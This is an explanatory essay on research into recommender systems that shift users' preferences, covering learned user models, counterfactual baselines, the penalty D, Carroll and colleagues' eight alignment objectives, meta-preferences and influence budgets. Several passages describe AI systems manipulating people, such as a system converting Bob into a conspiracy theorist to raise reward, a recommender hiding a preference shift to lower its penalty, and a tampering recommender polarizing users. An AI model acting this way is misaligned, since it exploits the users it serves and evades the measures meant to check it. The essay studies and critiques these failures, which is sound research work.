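Some algorithms learn the hidden transitions and the observation rule together. Carroll and colleagues considered the classic one, Baum-Welch, but it requires linear dynamics and a hidden state with a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither condition to hold for people. Instead, they fix the choice rule and train a neural network that maps a user's history directly to a belief about their preferences, without representing the internal state.

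For each step in the logs, the network reads the slates and choices through step t and outputs a belief over the preferences u_{t+1}. The fixed choice rule then combines this belief with the slate that the user saw next:

P(x_{t+1} | s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = Σ P(x_{t+1} | u_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) · P(u_{t+1} | s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}), summed over every possible u_{t+1}

Here s_{0:t} means all the slates from step 0 to step t, and x_{0:t} means the matching choices. This is the same sum that gave 0.61 for Sam, except that the network now supplies the 0.73 and 0.27 that came from Bayes' rule before. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the item the user picked, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

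The logs don't record preferences, so the network can't be trained on them directly, but it can be trained on how well its beliefs predict users' choices. Suppose 61% of users with Sam's record click politics on the next even slate. A network that outputs a belief of 0.73 predicts 61%, and its average penalty over those users is 0.670. A network that outputs 0.90 predicts 68%, and its average penalty is 0.684. Training on many such users therefore pushes the belief toward 0.73.

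The network learns about preference change in the same way. Suppose some users clicked sport repeatedly on even slates and then saw ten slates of 80% politics. Under the 10% conversion rule, about 65% of them are now politics fans. On their next even slate, 57% of them click politics, compared with the 27% we would expect from unchanged sport fans. The network can match this only by shifting its estimate for users with this kind of history toward politics. Even if the app never shows them an even slate again, 80% of them will click politics on the heavy slates, compared with 60% of unchanged sport fans. The choice rule fixes the rate for unchanged fans, so the gap is evidence that preferences have shifted.

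To find out what a network trained like this has learned about people, we have to give it histories and look at the beliefs it outputs, because it contains no transition rule we can read directly.

Carroll and colleagues used a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It follows the design of BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of a sequence. In their experiments every preference is a direction on a circle, so in our example politics could be at 0° and sport at 90°. The network's estimate is a probability distribution, a weighted mixture of four bell-shaped curves wrapped around the circle. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can represent someone like Sam, who in our example is probably a politics fan, possibly a sport fan, and never anything in between.

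The shape of the mixture also helps with a problem that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, which is that different beliefs can predict exactly the same choices. Before Sam clicks anything, an even split between the two kinds of fan predicts 50% politics clicks on an even slate, and so does certainty that Sam sits at 45° and likes both topics equally. No number of first clicks on even slates could distinguish these beliefs. On a slate of 80% politics, however, the split predicts 76% politics clicks and the 45° belief predicts 80%, so logs with varied slates can separate them. When the data fit several beliefs equally well, the kind of curve the network can draw determines which one it learns. Carroll and colleagues report that this was enough to recover good beliefs in their experiments, but they knew the shape of the preference space there because they had made it.

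### What the choice rule takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues argue that without a fixed choice rule or some comparable assumption, learning both what people prefer and how that changes seems too difficult. Part of the reason is that the formula contains only the product of β and the item's value, so a user with preferences (2, 0) and β = 1 makes exactly the same choices as a user with preferences (1, 0) and β = 2. The designer can't tell from logs whether someone likes politics twice as much or is twice as consistent about clicking it, and so has to settle this beforehand. In the 2022 experiments, all preferences have length 1 and the network gets the value of β for each region of the circle.

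Earlier work on preference shifts, including that of Evans and Kasirzadeh, assumed that the researcher knew the whole process by which users change. Assuming only that the researcher knows how preferences lead to clicks is much weaker, but it is still a substantial assumption. Hazrati and Ricci point out in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* that researchers had suggested several plausible choice models for simulations, but none had been shown to generate choices close to people's actual ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing candidate choice models by how well they predict held-out choices, and they test what happens when the model is wrong.

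The logit rule assumes that everyone picks something from every slate. People often close the app instead, but a designer can easily account for this by adding "none of these" to each slate as an extra item. Other influences on clicks are harder to remove. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists position bias, the extra attention that items get for being near the top of a ranking. The logit formula has no term for position, so if an app always puts politics first, the estimator will count some of that attention as a liking for politics.

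The formula treats every departure from preference as random noise, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe departures that go in one direction. In their hypothetical example, a smart pantry restocks according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and used to buy only small bags to limit how many they ate, but the pantry orders larger bags because the crisps keep running out. Kleinberg and colleagues also report an audit of Facebook's feed in the United States, which ranked posts from friends of another race lower, although users said when asked that they valued those posts equally. They attribute the gap partly to quick, automatic clicking. A logit estimator trained on those clicks would infer that users prefer posts from friends of their own race. That inference fits the narrow definition, on which a preference is whatever explains the next choice, but the estimator can't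 distinguish a change in what Sam values from a change in how often Sam clicks without thinking.

### Running a new policy on simulated users

With a trained network, a designer can forecast how an undeployed policy π′ would affect existing users. The procedure, which Carroll and colleagues call Algorithm 1, takes a user's logged history through step T, π′, the network, and a future step H at which to stop.

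1. The network reads the history and outputs a belief over the user's next preferences.
2. The new policy reads the same history and produces the next slate.
3. The choice rule turns the belief and the slate into click probabilities, and the program draws one click at random from them.
4. The program appends the slate and the simulated click to the history, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step until it reaches H.
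5. The program runs the whole simulation N times and averages the beliefs at each future step.

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), Yao, Halpern and colleagues had already used this loop, in which a recommender and a user model take turns, to generate artificial histories. Carroll and colleagues instead derived the user model from logs.

The program has to draw each click at random because the policy reacts to clicks. Suppose π′ fills 80% of the next slate with whichever topic the user clicked last. Sam has clicked politics once, on an even slate, so the belief stands at 0.73 and the next slate is 80% politics. The chance of another politics click is 0.73 × 0.92 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.83. In 83% of simulations, then, Sam clicks politics and the following slate is again 80% politics. In the other 17%, Sam clicks sport and the following slate is 80% sport. If the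 program always took the most likely click, every simulated Sam would click politics at every step.

Averaging also separates what the program learns about Sam from changes in Sam's preferences. Suppose that slates don't affect preferences. The belief that Sam is a politics fan rises to 0.81 after a simulated politics click and falls to 0.36 after a simulated sport click. The average over all the simulations is 0.83 × 0.81 + 0.17 × 0.36, which is 0.73 again. The program drew the clicks from its own belief, so on average they don't change that belief. If we bring back the 10% conversion rule, the average rises to 0.76. The slate also raises the forecast of politics clicks from 61% to 83%, but that alone doesn't move the averaged belief. Provided that the network has learned well, any movement in the averaged belief is therefore a predicted preference shift.

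Designers can repeat this for every user and add up the results to see how a whole population's preferences would shift. They can also start with an empty history, so that the network's first estimate describes a typical newcomer and each simulation in effect creates a new user. Either way, if the new policy behaves very differently from the old ones, the simulated histories soon stop resembling the logged ones. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms, which have run many policies over the years, have logs varied enough to include similar histories.

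### Replaying the past under another policy

Algorithm 1 starts from people as they are today, after years of using the old recommender. Suppose an app has shown 100 sport fans ten slates of 80% politics. By the 10% rule, 65 of them have become politics fans. Algorithm 1 forecasts that ten more such slates would convert another 23. The policy therefore looks about a third as influential as it is, because it has already converted most of the people it could. A policy of even slates would look neutral, though all 100 people would still be sport fans if the app had used it from the start.

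To estimate how much of users' current taste the old recommender produced, a designer needs a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what a user's preferences would have been if another policy had chosen the slates from the first day. Forecasts that start from today can't provide this, because they only predict what will happen to present users. Penalized training also needs the counterfactual, since it compares the preferences a recommender induces in a user with those the user would have had under a safer policy.

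A designer who knew the true dynamics would need only two calculations. The first, called smoothing, estimates the user's internal state at step 0 from the whole record, because Sam's clicks in week three are also evidence of what Sam liked on day one. The second starts from that estimate and runs the dynamics forward with the other policy's slates.

The learned version uses a separate network for each calculation. To estimate initial preferences, a network reads the slates and choices from step 1 onward and outputs a belief over u_0. Training works as before, except that the network must predict the user's first choice from later ones. Because it doesn't see the first choice, the estimate leaves that evidence out, and Carroll and colleagues add it afterwards:

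P(u_0 | whole record) ∝ P(x_0 | s_0, u_0) · P(u_0 | record from step 1 on)

If Sam's later behaviour gives a probability of 0.73 that Sam started out as a politics fan, but Sam's first click was on sport from an even slate, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the corrected probability is 0.5. If that first slate had been 80% politics, choosing sport would have been stronger evidence that Sam didn't start out as a politics fan, and the probability would be 0.36.

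The formula assumes that, once we know the initial preferences, the later record doesn't depend on the first click. This is true of the slates in the paper's simulated logs, because the old policy picked them without looking at clicks, but it is usually false on a real app. Suppose everyone's first slate is even and the app fills the next slate with whichever topic the user clicked. Then everyone in the logs whose second slate is full of politics clicked politics first, so the network should give that click a probability of 1. Even a belief of 1 gives it a probability of only 0.73, so training pushes the belief toward 1, although one politics click on an even slate justifies a belief of only 0.73. A designer could avoid this by training the network only on users whose slates didn't depend on their clicks, such as a small group who see random content.

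The network for the second calculation is like the one in Algorithm 1, but it also takes the belief about initial preferences as an input. Carroll and colleagues train it to reconstruct each user's actual history from that belief, so it learns how users with given initial preferences change in response to the slates they see. Algorithm 2 estimates Sam's initial preferences from Sam's real record, discards the record, and runs Algorithm 1 from an empty history with the other policy choosing the slates.

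Discarding the record loses information about Sam's initial state. Exact inference would recover all of that state, including details such as what Sam expected the app to show, but the learned version keeps only a belief about preferences. Two users who began with the same preferences but different expectations therefore get the same replay.

The experiments also didn't use Algorithm 2 as written. Carroll and colleagues wanted to replay the random recommender, which shows the same mix of content whatever the user clicks, so they didn't need to simulate clicks to know the slates. Instead, they trained the network to output the counterfactual belief for any step directly. Their results therefore don't test the full replay under a policy that reacts to the user, which a company would need to compare two of its own recommenders.

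### Compared with other user models

De Pasquale and colleagues give a very clear example of a hand-written rule for how people change. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, a recommended item has a stance r on the same scale, and the opinion moves part of the way toward the item:

x_{t+1} = (1 − α) x_t + α r_t

Suppose α = 0.1 and the recommender shows items at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone else. Two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 are at 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps. The formula produces this polarization, and in the tutorial's simulations, mixing in some random content reduces it. In the simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, where opposing posts harden people's views, mixing in random content would make polarization worse. Both rules are reasonable guesses about how people's preferences change, but the choice between them largely determines the predicted effect of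 a diverse feed. This is the strongest reason to learn the rule from logs, if the logs are good enough.

Such simulators can also have a hidden layer, as the 2022 method does. *Monte Carlo Rollout Policy for Recommendation Systems with Dynamic User Behavior* (2021) gives each user one of four hidden levels of interest in each item, from low to very high, and the recommender sees only likes and skips. *RecSim NG* (2021), a toolkit for building simulators, lets researchers combine a choice model with hidden user states that evolve by a rule the researchers specify. Researchers still build feedback loops by hand, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) does to study whether recommenders narrow what people consume.

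Other researchers do learn from logs but aim to predict behaviour. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) fits a click model to past data and then trains a recommender on the simulated clicks. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) is closer to Carroll and colleagues' work because its model also learns a reward function for the user, but it uses the model to find a recommender with more clicks and higher long-term reward. Carroll and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used such learned models to measure how a hypothetical recommender would affect its users.

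Many newer simulators rely on large language models. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes them on logged feedback to imitate real users better. According to a review of this work in *SR-Agent* (2026), such simulators mostly produce responses, engagement or sequences of interactions, and one evaluation found that they can differ systematically from real people. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the causes of a user's behavior. It reconstructs what the user chose and which alternatives were available, then has a language model infer the beliefs and preferences that would explain the choice. The result is a written persona, which is easier to read than a distribution on a circle but doesn't supply the numbers that a penalty in training needs.

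A model of behaviour alone could still reveal some preference shifts. If it takes the slate as an input, a designer can simulate a year of the new recommender and use the model to predict the user's clicks on one fixed even slate, before and after. This would be a simulated version of showing Maria the January slate again in June, and it wouldn't need the logit formula. For the sport fans in the example, politics would get 27% of predicted clicks before a run of heavy slates. Afterwards it would still get 27% if nothing had changed, and 57% if 65 of every 100 had converted. Carroll and colleagues mention defining their measures on behaviour, but reject it because they would lose the structure of preferences. That structure gives a value for every item under every set of preferences, including items the user never saw and preferences the user never had. With those values, a designer can work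 out what the posts Sam picked under a new recommender would have been worth to Sam under the old one.

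## Safe shifts: which changes to compare against

The estimator predicts how a policy would change a user's preferences, but a designer still has to decide whether to worry about the change. Engagement doesn't help with that decision because it scores each choice by the user's preferences at the time, so it was the same when Maria's preferences reversed. A designer who maximizes engagement alone in effect puts no penalty on changing her preferences.

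Carroll and colleagues list a few courses of preference change that they have some reason to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and flag a predicted shift for a closer look if it strays far from these. Penalizing bad shifts directly would require a definition that covers music, politics and dieting, and people disagree about all three. They compare their approach to marking out a region of trust within which "things shouldn't go too bad". It resembles research on preventing side effects, meaning damage that a system's reward function leaves out. That research also needs a baseline to compare the system's effects with.

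The list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so the method will flag some harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues accept these false alarms for the sake of caution. But the method will also miss harm if a shift on the list is unsafe.

### Two baselines

The simplest approach is to compare the user's preferences at every step with their *initial preferences*, u₀, and treat any shift as unsafe. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, because people routinely change without an app's influence. They also warn that a system that blindly optimized for closeness to u₀ would act to keep its users from changing.

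Their other baseline is how preferences would have changed without interference from the recommender. The ideal case is an "omniscient" user, who can see and take in everything on the platform and has full control over how their own preferences develop. No such user exists, but a designer can remove the recommender's power to decide which part of the collection the user sees. A random recommender ignores the user's history and fills each slate with a random sample of the collection, so if a fifth of all items are about sport, about a fifth of each slate is too. The change a user would undergo with this recommender is the *natural preference shift*.

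Random slates also give users a more accurate idea of what is available. If an app shows Sam almost nothing but politics, Sam may come to think it has little else to offer. The simulated users in the 2022 paper form such expectations from the slates they see, and drift toward preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy.

Still, a person with random slates is far from the ideal, because they would see perhaps ten items out of millions, whereas the omniscient user could look at everything before choosing. Random slates also differ from having no recommender at all, although Carroll and colleagues describe them as an approximation to it. Without a recommender, Maria would search, browse and ask her friends. A random sample of uploads also reflects the existing recommender's past influence, since people tend to upload what it promotes.

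A policy can also match one baseline but not the other. In the 2022 simulation, users start with preferences near 130° on the circle, and random slates move most of them toward 80°. A policy that kept everyone at 130° would match the initial preferences but depart from the natural shift.

### The measure and what it misses

Carroll and colleagues measure the gap between the induced shift and the safe one like this:

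D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t(induced) − x_t · u_t(safe) ]

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t under the policy, u_t(induced) is the user's preferences at that step, and u_t(safe) is what those preferences would be on the safe course. E averages over chance, including uncertainty about the safe course. The first product is ordinary engagement. The second is the *safe-shift score*, the value of the same item under the safe preferences. D is total engagement minus the total safe-shift score, so it is high when users value what they pick much more than they would have on the safe course. Designers can subtract D from the reward when they train a recommender.

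On the circle of directions that the experiments use, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a recommender has moved a user from 130° to 270°, and we use the initial preferences as the baseline. What the user adds to D at one step depends on the item they pick:

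| Item picked | Value at 270° (induced) | Value at 130° (initial) | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 |
| At 200° | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| At 130° | −0.77 | 1.00 | −1.77 |

The user's preferences have shifted by the same 140° in every row. The item at 200° lies halfway between the old and new preferences, so it has the same value under both and D is zero. The item at 130° suits the old preferences better, so D is negative. Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but a distance can't be negative. Because D is signed, its values add up to zero when a user picks an item at 270° one day and one at 130° the next.

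People mostly choose what they like, so D usually reflects a shift when the slates are varied. Under the logit choice rule with β = 4, a user at 270° who chooses from slates spread evenly around the circle adds about 1.52 to D per step. With β = 1, the same user chooses less consistently and adds 0.79. But the recommender controls the slates, and if it fills them with items near 200°, D stays near zero even though the user's preferences are still 140° from where they began. A policy could therefore lower D by hiding a shift, though it would lose engagement.

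D also grows slowly at the start of a gradual drift, because the cosine hardly falls over small angles. For a user who always picks an item that exactly matches their current preferences, a shift of 10° adds 0.015 per step and a shift of 90° adds 1. If the recommender moves this user from 130° to 270° in ten equal steps, D is about 8.3. The first three steps, which cover 42°, contribute only 0.4.

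Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure for D. The plain angle between the two sets of preferences would be 140° in every row of the table. D has one advantage over the angle because it ignores differences in preference that don't affect the value of anything the user picks.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Maria knows nothing about opera but would like to enjoy it. Her preferences are at 130° and opera is at 200°. The app leads her from film music to short arias and then to whole operas, and by autumn she loves them. If the baseline is her initial preferences, each opera she picks adds 1 − cos 70° = 0.66 to D. The natural shift is probably no better as a baseline, because only one item in several hundred may be opera, so with random slates Maria would rarely have seen any and would still be near 130°. Both baselines therefore penalize a change she wanted.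 The omniscient Maria might well have learned to love opera, so the random recommender is a poor proxy for the ideal here.

Initial preferences are a misleading baseline for a person leaving an addiction. Suppose a man joins the app hooked on gambling videos, at 0°, and gradually comes to prefer cycling, at 90°. Every cycling video he picks adds 1 to D, while a complete relapse into gambling videos adds nothing. Measured against this baseline, his recovery looks like a suspicious shift and his relapse looks safe. The baseline also depends on when the records begin, because if an earlier version of the app got him hooked, his "initial" preferences already include the harm.

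The natural shift may work better as a baseline. If gambling makes up a small part of the collection, his interest might fade with random slates, and the baseline would accept the change. But if random slates would show him enough gambling to keep the habit going, his natural course is continued addiction and the error returns. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) concede a similar problem with their own proposal. They say a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient when a person's existing course already involves harm, such as addiction.

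The natural shift is meant for cases like that of a teenager whose interests would change anyway. If the comparison is with initial preferences, every choice by a sixteen-year-old who has outgrown the cartoons she liked at thirteen adds to D, whatever the app did. The natural shift includes her growing up, so comparing against it should remove that change, provided the learned model was trained on enough teenagers over enough time to predict it. That would take records covering years, and the simulated logs in the 2022 paper covered only ten steps per user. Teenagers are also more sensitive than adults to novelty and peer approval, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review. A random sample of everything on the platform might change a thirteen-year-old in ways her parents would not consider safe.

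A random feed can also do harm directly, and using the natural shift as the baseline then leads to a more dangerous kind of error. In the political simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, where opposing posts harden users' views, a random recommender would show a strong-left user about ten right-wing posts over 30 steps and raise the probability of clicking a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.68. The recommender that had learned to tamper raised it only to about 0.60. A designer who used the random feed as the baseline would find that the tampering recommender left its users less polarized than the "safe" one. Comparing against users' initial preferences would reveal the polarization under both recommenders. This is a good reason to use both baselines, as Carroll and colleagues do in training, although the opera and gambling cases show that both can be wrong at once.

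### Whose preferences should judge

Both baselines judge Maria's choices by preferences she no longer has or never had. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by extending the Markov decision process to people who change. Instead of a single reward function, its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has a set Θ of possible "cognitive states" and a separate reward function R_θ for each state θ. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so it is broader than u_t.

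In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing them to him makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values seeing them at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of these values, using Bob's current preferences at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing gives 20 and showing conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing gives 30 and showing them gives 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use this objective.

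No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*. To choose a policy, the designer has to decide which version of Bob counts. They compare eight natural ways to do this:

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
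| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so winning people over always helps |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people in, or leave them unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Gives up on improving the natural course and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the policy must leave the natural course unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
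| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step at a time | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward moving people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

They conclude that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny, but one example is enough to show that an objective can fail. They also assume that everyone's reward functions are known, so better estimates of preferences would not remove the difficulty.

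The row on natural shifts matters most here, because the 2022 paper used a similar objective. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the natural-shifts objective works better than initial reward. When the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state, and the objective evaluates the system's later actions by his natural preferences. Under initial reward, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, because he wanted them at the start.

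But judging by a safe course does not remove the incentive to influence people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He never gets around to it by himself, but an AI assistant could motivate him, and he would hate being a poet. Without the assistant, Derek would keep wanting to write, so a life of poetry rates as a success by his natural preferences, and an assistant that maximizes his natural-shifts reward pushes him into it. He then values his life at −10 per step. Under D, this would score as an excellent result, because the induced Derek dislikes what he is doing while the safe Derek would value it, which makes the difference negative. The 2022 training objective reduces this problem because it also counts current engagement, so poet Derek's unhappiness would lower the total.

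ParetoUD is meant to avoid choosing among a person's versions. It allows only policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. It also requires Pareto efficiency, a condition from economics that rules out a policy if another unambiguously desirable one is better by at least one of those reward functions and worse by none. The system can still influence people, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would consider worse than doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

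Doing nothing always meets ParetoUD's first condition, but it fails the second whenever some other policy helps one version of the person and harms none. Kanwal and Tran therefore go too far in objecting that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD. Their worry is still reasonable in practice, since people who could change a lot could usually come to have preferences against almost anything.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a recommender, because an app has to show something when it opens. Carroll and colleagues, in an example about clickbait, treat showing ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site that ranked posts by users' votes would show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The random recommender is another candidate, and the two could give quite different natural courses for the same user.

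The most troubling example for any formula is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100, but once she is exercising she has more energy and values nudges at 100. Her case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the mathematics can recommend one and forbid the other. D has the same limitation. It gives the same number to two shifts that involve the same angles and choices, whether the person has moved toward exercise or toward conspiracy theories.

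### Preferences about preferences

Diana and Bob may differ in what they want to want. Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, while Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers need this information. They think penalizing the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that random slates are a poor way to define the right kind. Some users welcome shifts that the recommender caused, so "causal analysis alone won't cut it" for finding out whether a person wanted a shift.

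A *meta-preference* is a preference about a preference. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes exercise and regrets it has a guilty hatred. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. Ashton and Franklin treat such wishes about future preferences separately, because a person can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. They consider it bad to push people against these wishes, and also bad to prevent people from fulfilling them. A recommender that stayed strictly with either baseline would risk the second, since it would leave the mushroom-hater hating mushrooms and the gambler gambling.

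People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a *preference-change preference*. Sam might be glad to become interested in politics through good reporting, but furious to learn that the app had produced the same interest with infuriating headlines. If Sam made the same choices in both cases, D would be the same, because it compares only where preferences end up.

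Their argument also applies to the omniscient user. Many theories hold that serving people's interests means respecting the preferences they would have with full information, calm reflection and enough time. But Franklin and colleagues point out that favoring those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might not accept the omniscient version of themselves as a judge. So the ideal behind the natural shift already involves a choice about whose preferences count.

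Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask whether the user was comfortable with that change before showing the item, much as film ratings warn people about what a film contains. This would need the same kind of preference-dynamics model that Carroll and colleagues try to learn. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If the app had wrongly classified someone as a fan of 1970s musicals, they could say so, and the app could treat the clicks behind that inference as an anomaly.

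A platform that asks users for permission to change their preferences could word its questions to get it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the wording of a question can change people's answers and that measuring preferences partly creates them. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might also change people's meta-preferences and so obtain their consent to further changes. They argue that meta-preferences are harder to change than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change that wish too. They consider it an open question how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

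Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they do not say how to weigh the two. Carroll and colleagues leave meta-preferences out of their 2024 formal model and list this as a limitation. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another, so that Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to being shown the theories. That would help with an objection Bob makes beforehand, but he may be glad of the change once converted, and the designer would again have to choose between his earlier and later judgments.

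### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that no system can avoid influencing people who use it for long, so designers should limit how much. They compare the policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each step t, they take the expected preference state θ_t under each policy and measure the distance d between the two:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within an *influence budget*, B, and Δ(t) never exceeds a per-step limit, δ_max.

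Suppose Sam's political opinion lies on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay at 0.5 under the baseline. The budget B is 2, and δ_max is 0.3. A policy that moves Sam to 0.6 and keeps Sam there uses 0.1 of the budget at every step and exhausts it after 20 steps. A policy that moves Sam to 0.8 for five steps and then lets the effect wear off uses 1.5. A mild but lasting change can therefore use more of the budget than a strong but temporary one. This seems right for a political conversion but wrong for Maria's love of opera, which would keep using her budget for as long as it lasted.

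These conditions avoid two weaknesses of D. The distance can't be negative, and it compares the preferences themselves, so it would register the user's move from 130° to 270° whichever item they picked. The conditions are also strict limits, so a policy can't make up for an excessive shift with more engagement. When preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation under each policy, like showing Maria her January slate again.

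But measuring the distance between averages can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a policy has an equal chance of pushing Sam's opinion to 0.2 or to 0.8. The expected opinion is 0.5, the same as under the baseline, so Δ is zero even though Sam's opinion is certain to change. A designer could fix this by averaging the distances over possible outcomes instead.

Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps Δ(t), the whole gap between the two policies at step t. With δ_max at 0.3, the policy could move Sam by 0.3 in a single step but could never move Sam by 0.4, however slowly. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

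Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" for their limits on how a system may change a person, which a designer could set without asking that person. Another of their rules requires that people not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end. By itself, that rule has the same problem as final reward in the 2024 comparison, because Bob is satisfied once he has been converted. The influence budget could make up for this by limiting how far the system can shift his preferences before his satisfaction is judged.

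Kanwal and Tran do not recommend one baseline for every case. Minimal intervention may suit some settings, while for educational software they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. For Maria, π₀ might be a good opera teacher, and for the gambler a course of treatment. These baselines would handle both cases much better than random slates, but someone would have to decide in advance what kind of help each user should get. Kanwal and Tran also leave open the values of B and δ_max and the choice of distance d, and they report no experiments.

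## Penalizing shifts during training

Unlike Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues tested their idea by training recommenders with it. They used a penalty rather than a fixed budget. The recommender still earns reward for engagement, but it loses reward as its users' preferences move away from the two baselines.

### The penalized objective

Consider one step at which Maria picks a video. Let e be the video's value by her current preferences, i its value by her initial preferences, and n its value by the preferences she would have had with random slates. Then e is her engagement, and i and n are the two safe-shift scores. The distance D from her initial preferences is the sum of e − i over all steps, and the distance from her natural shift is the sum of e − n. Subtracting both distances from total engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

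Σ e − ν₁ Σ (e − i) − ν₂ Σ (e − n) = Σ [ (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) e + ν₁ i + ν₂ n ]

Dividing everything by the same positive number doesn't change which policy scores best. As long as ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ and get

Σ [ e + ν₁′ i + ν₂′ n ], where ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)

Carroll and colleagues set ν₁′ and ν₂′ to 1, which makes ν₁ and ν₂ both 1/3. In effect, three versions of Maria rate every video she picks, and the recommender is trained to raise the total. If ν₁ + ν₂ were 1, her current self's rating would not count. If the sum were above 1, the recommender would be rewarded when her current self disliked the video she picked.

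Suppose Maria started at 130° on the circle of preferences and random slates would by now have taken her to 80°. If the recommender has moved her to 270° and she picks a video at 270°, the ratings under her current preferences, her initial ones and those random slates would have produced are 1, −0.77 and −0.98, for a total of −0.75. If she is still at 130° and picks a video there, the ratings are 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64. Both cases score the same on engagement alone. The total is highest, at 2.81, if she is at 105° and picks a video there, so the objective favors a point midway between the two baselines.

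To train with this objective, a program simulates users step by step, much as it does to forecast a policy's effects. At each step it estimates the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had by then under the safe policy. It uses these estimates to compute the reward for the step, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward.

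The pseudocode for this procedure, Algorithm 3 in the paper's appendix, has a sign error. It sets the reward to engagement plus D, while the objective in the text subtracts D. With the initial preferences as the only baseline, the printed reward would be 1 + 1.77 = 2.77 if Maria had moved to 270° and 1 if she hadn't moved, so anyone who copied the pseudocode would train a recommender to shift people's preferences. The experiments presumably used the right sign, since the penalized recommenders' safe-shift scores went up.

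### A world where shifting users pays

The simulated platform divides the circle into 36 bins of 10°, and a slate is a set of proportions over the bins. The platform's collection covers the circle evenly. Users' initial preferences are distributed around 130° with a standard deviation of 20°.

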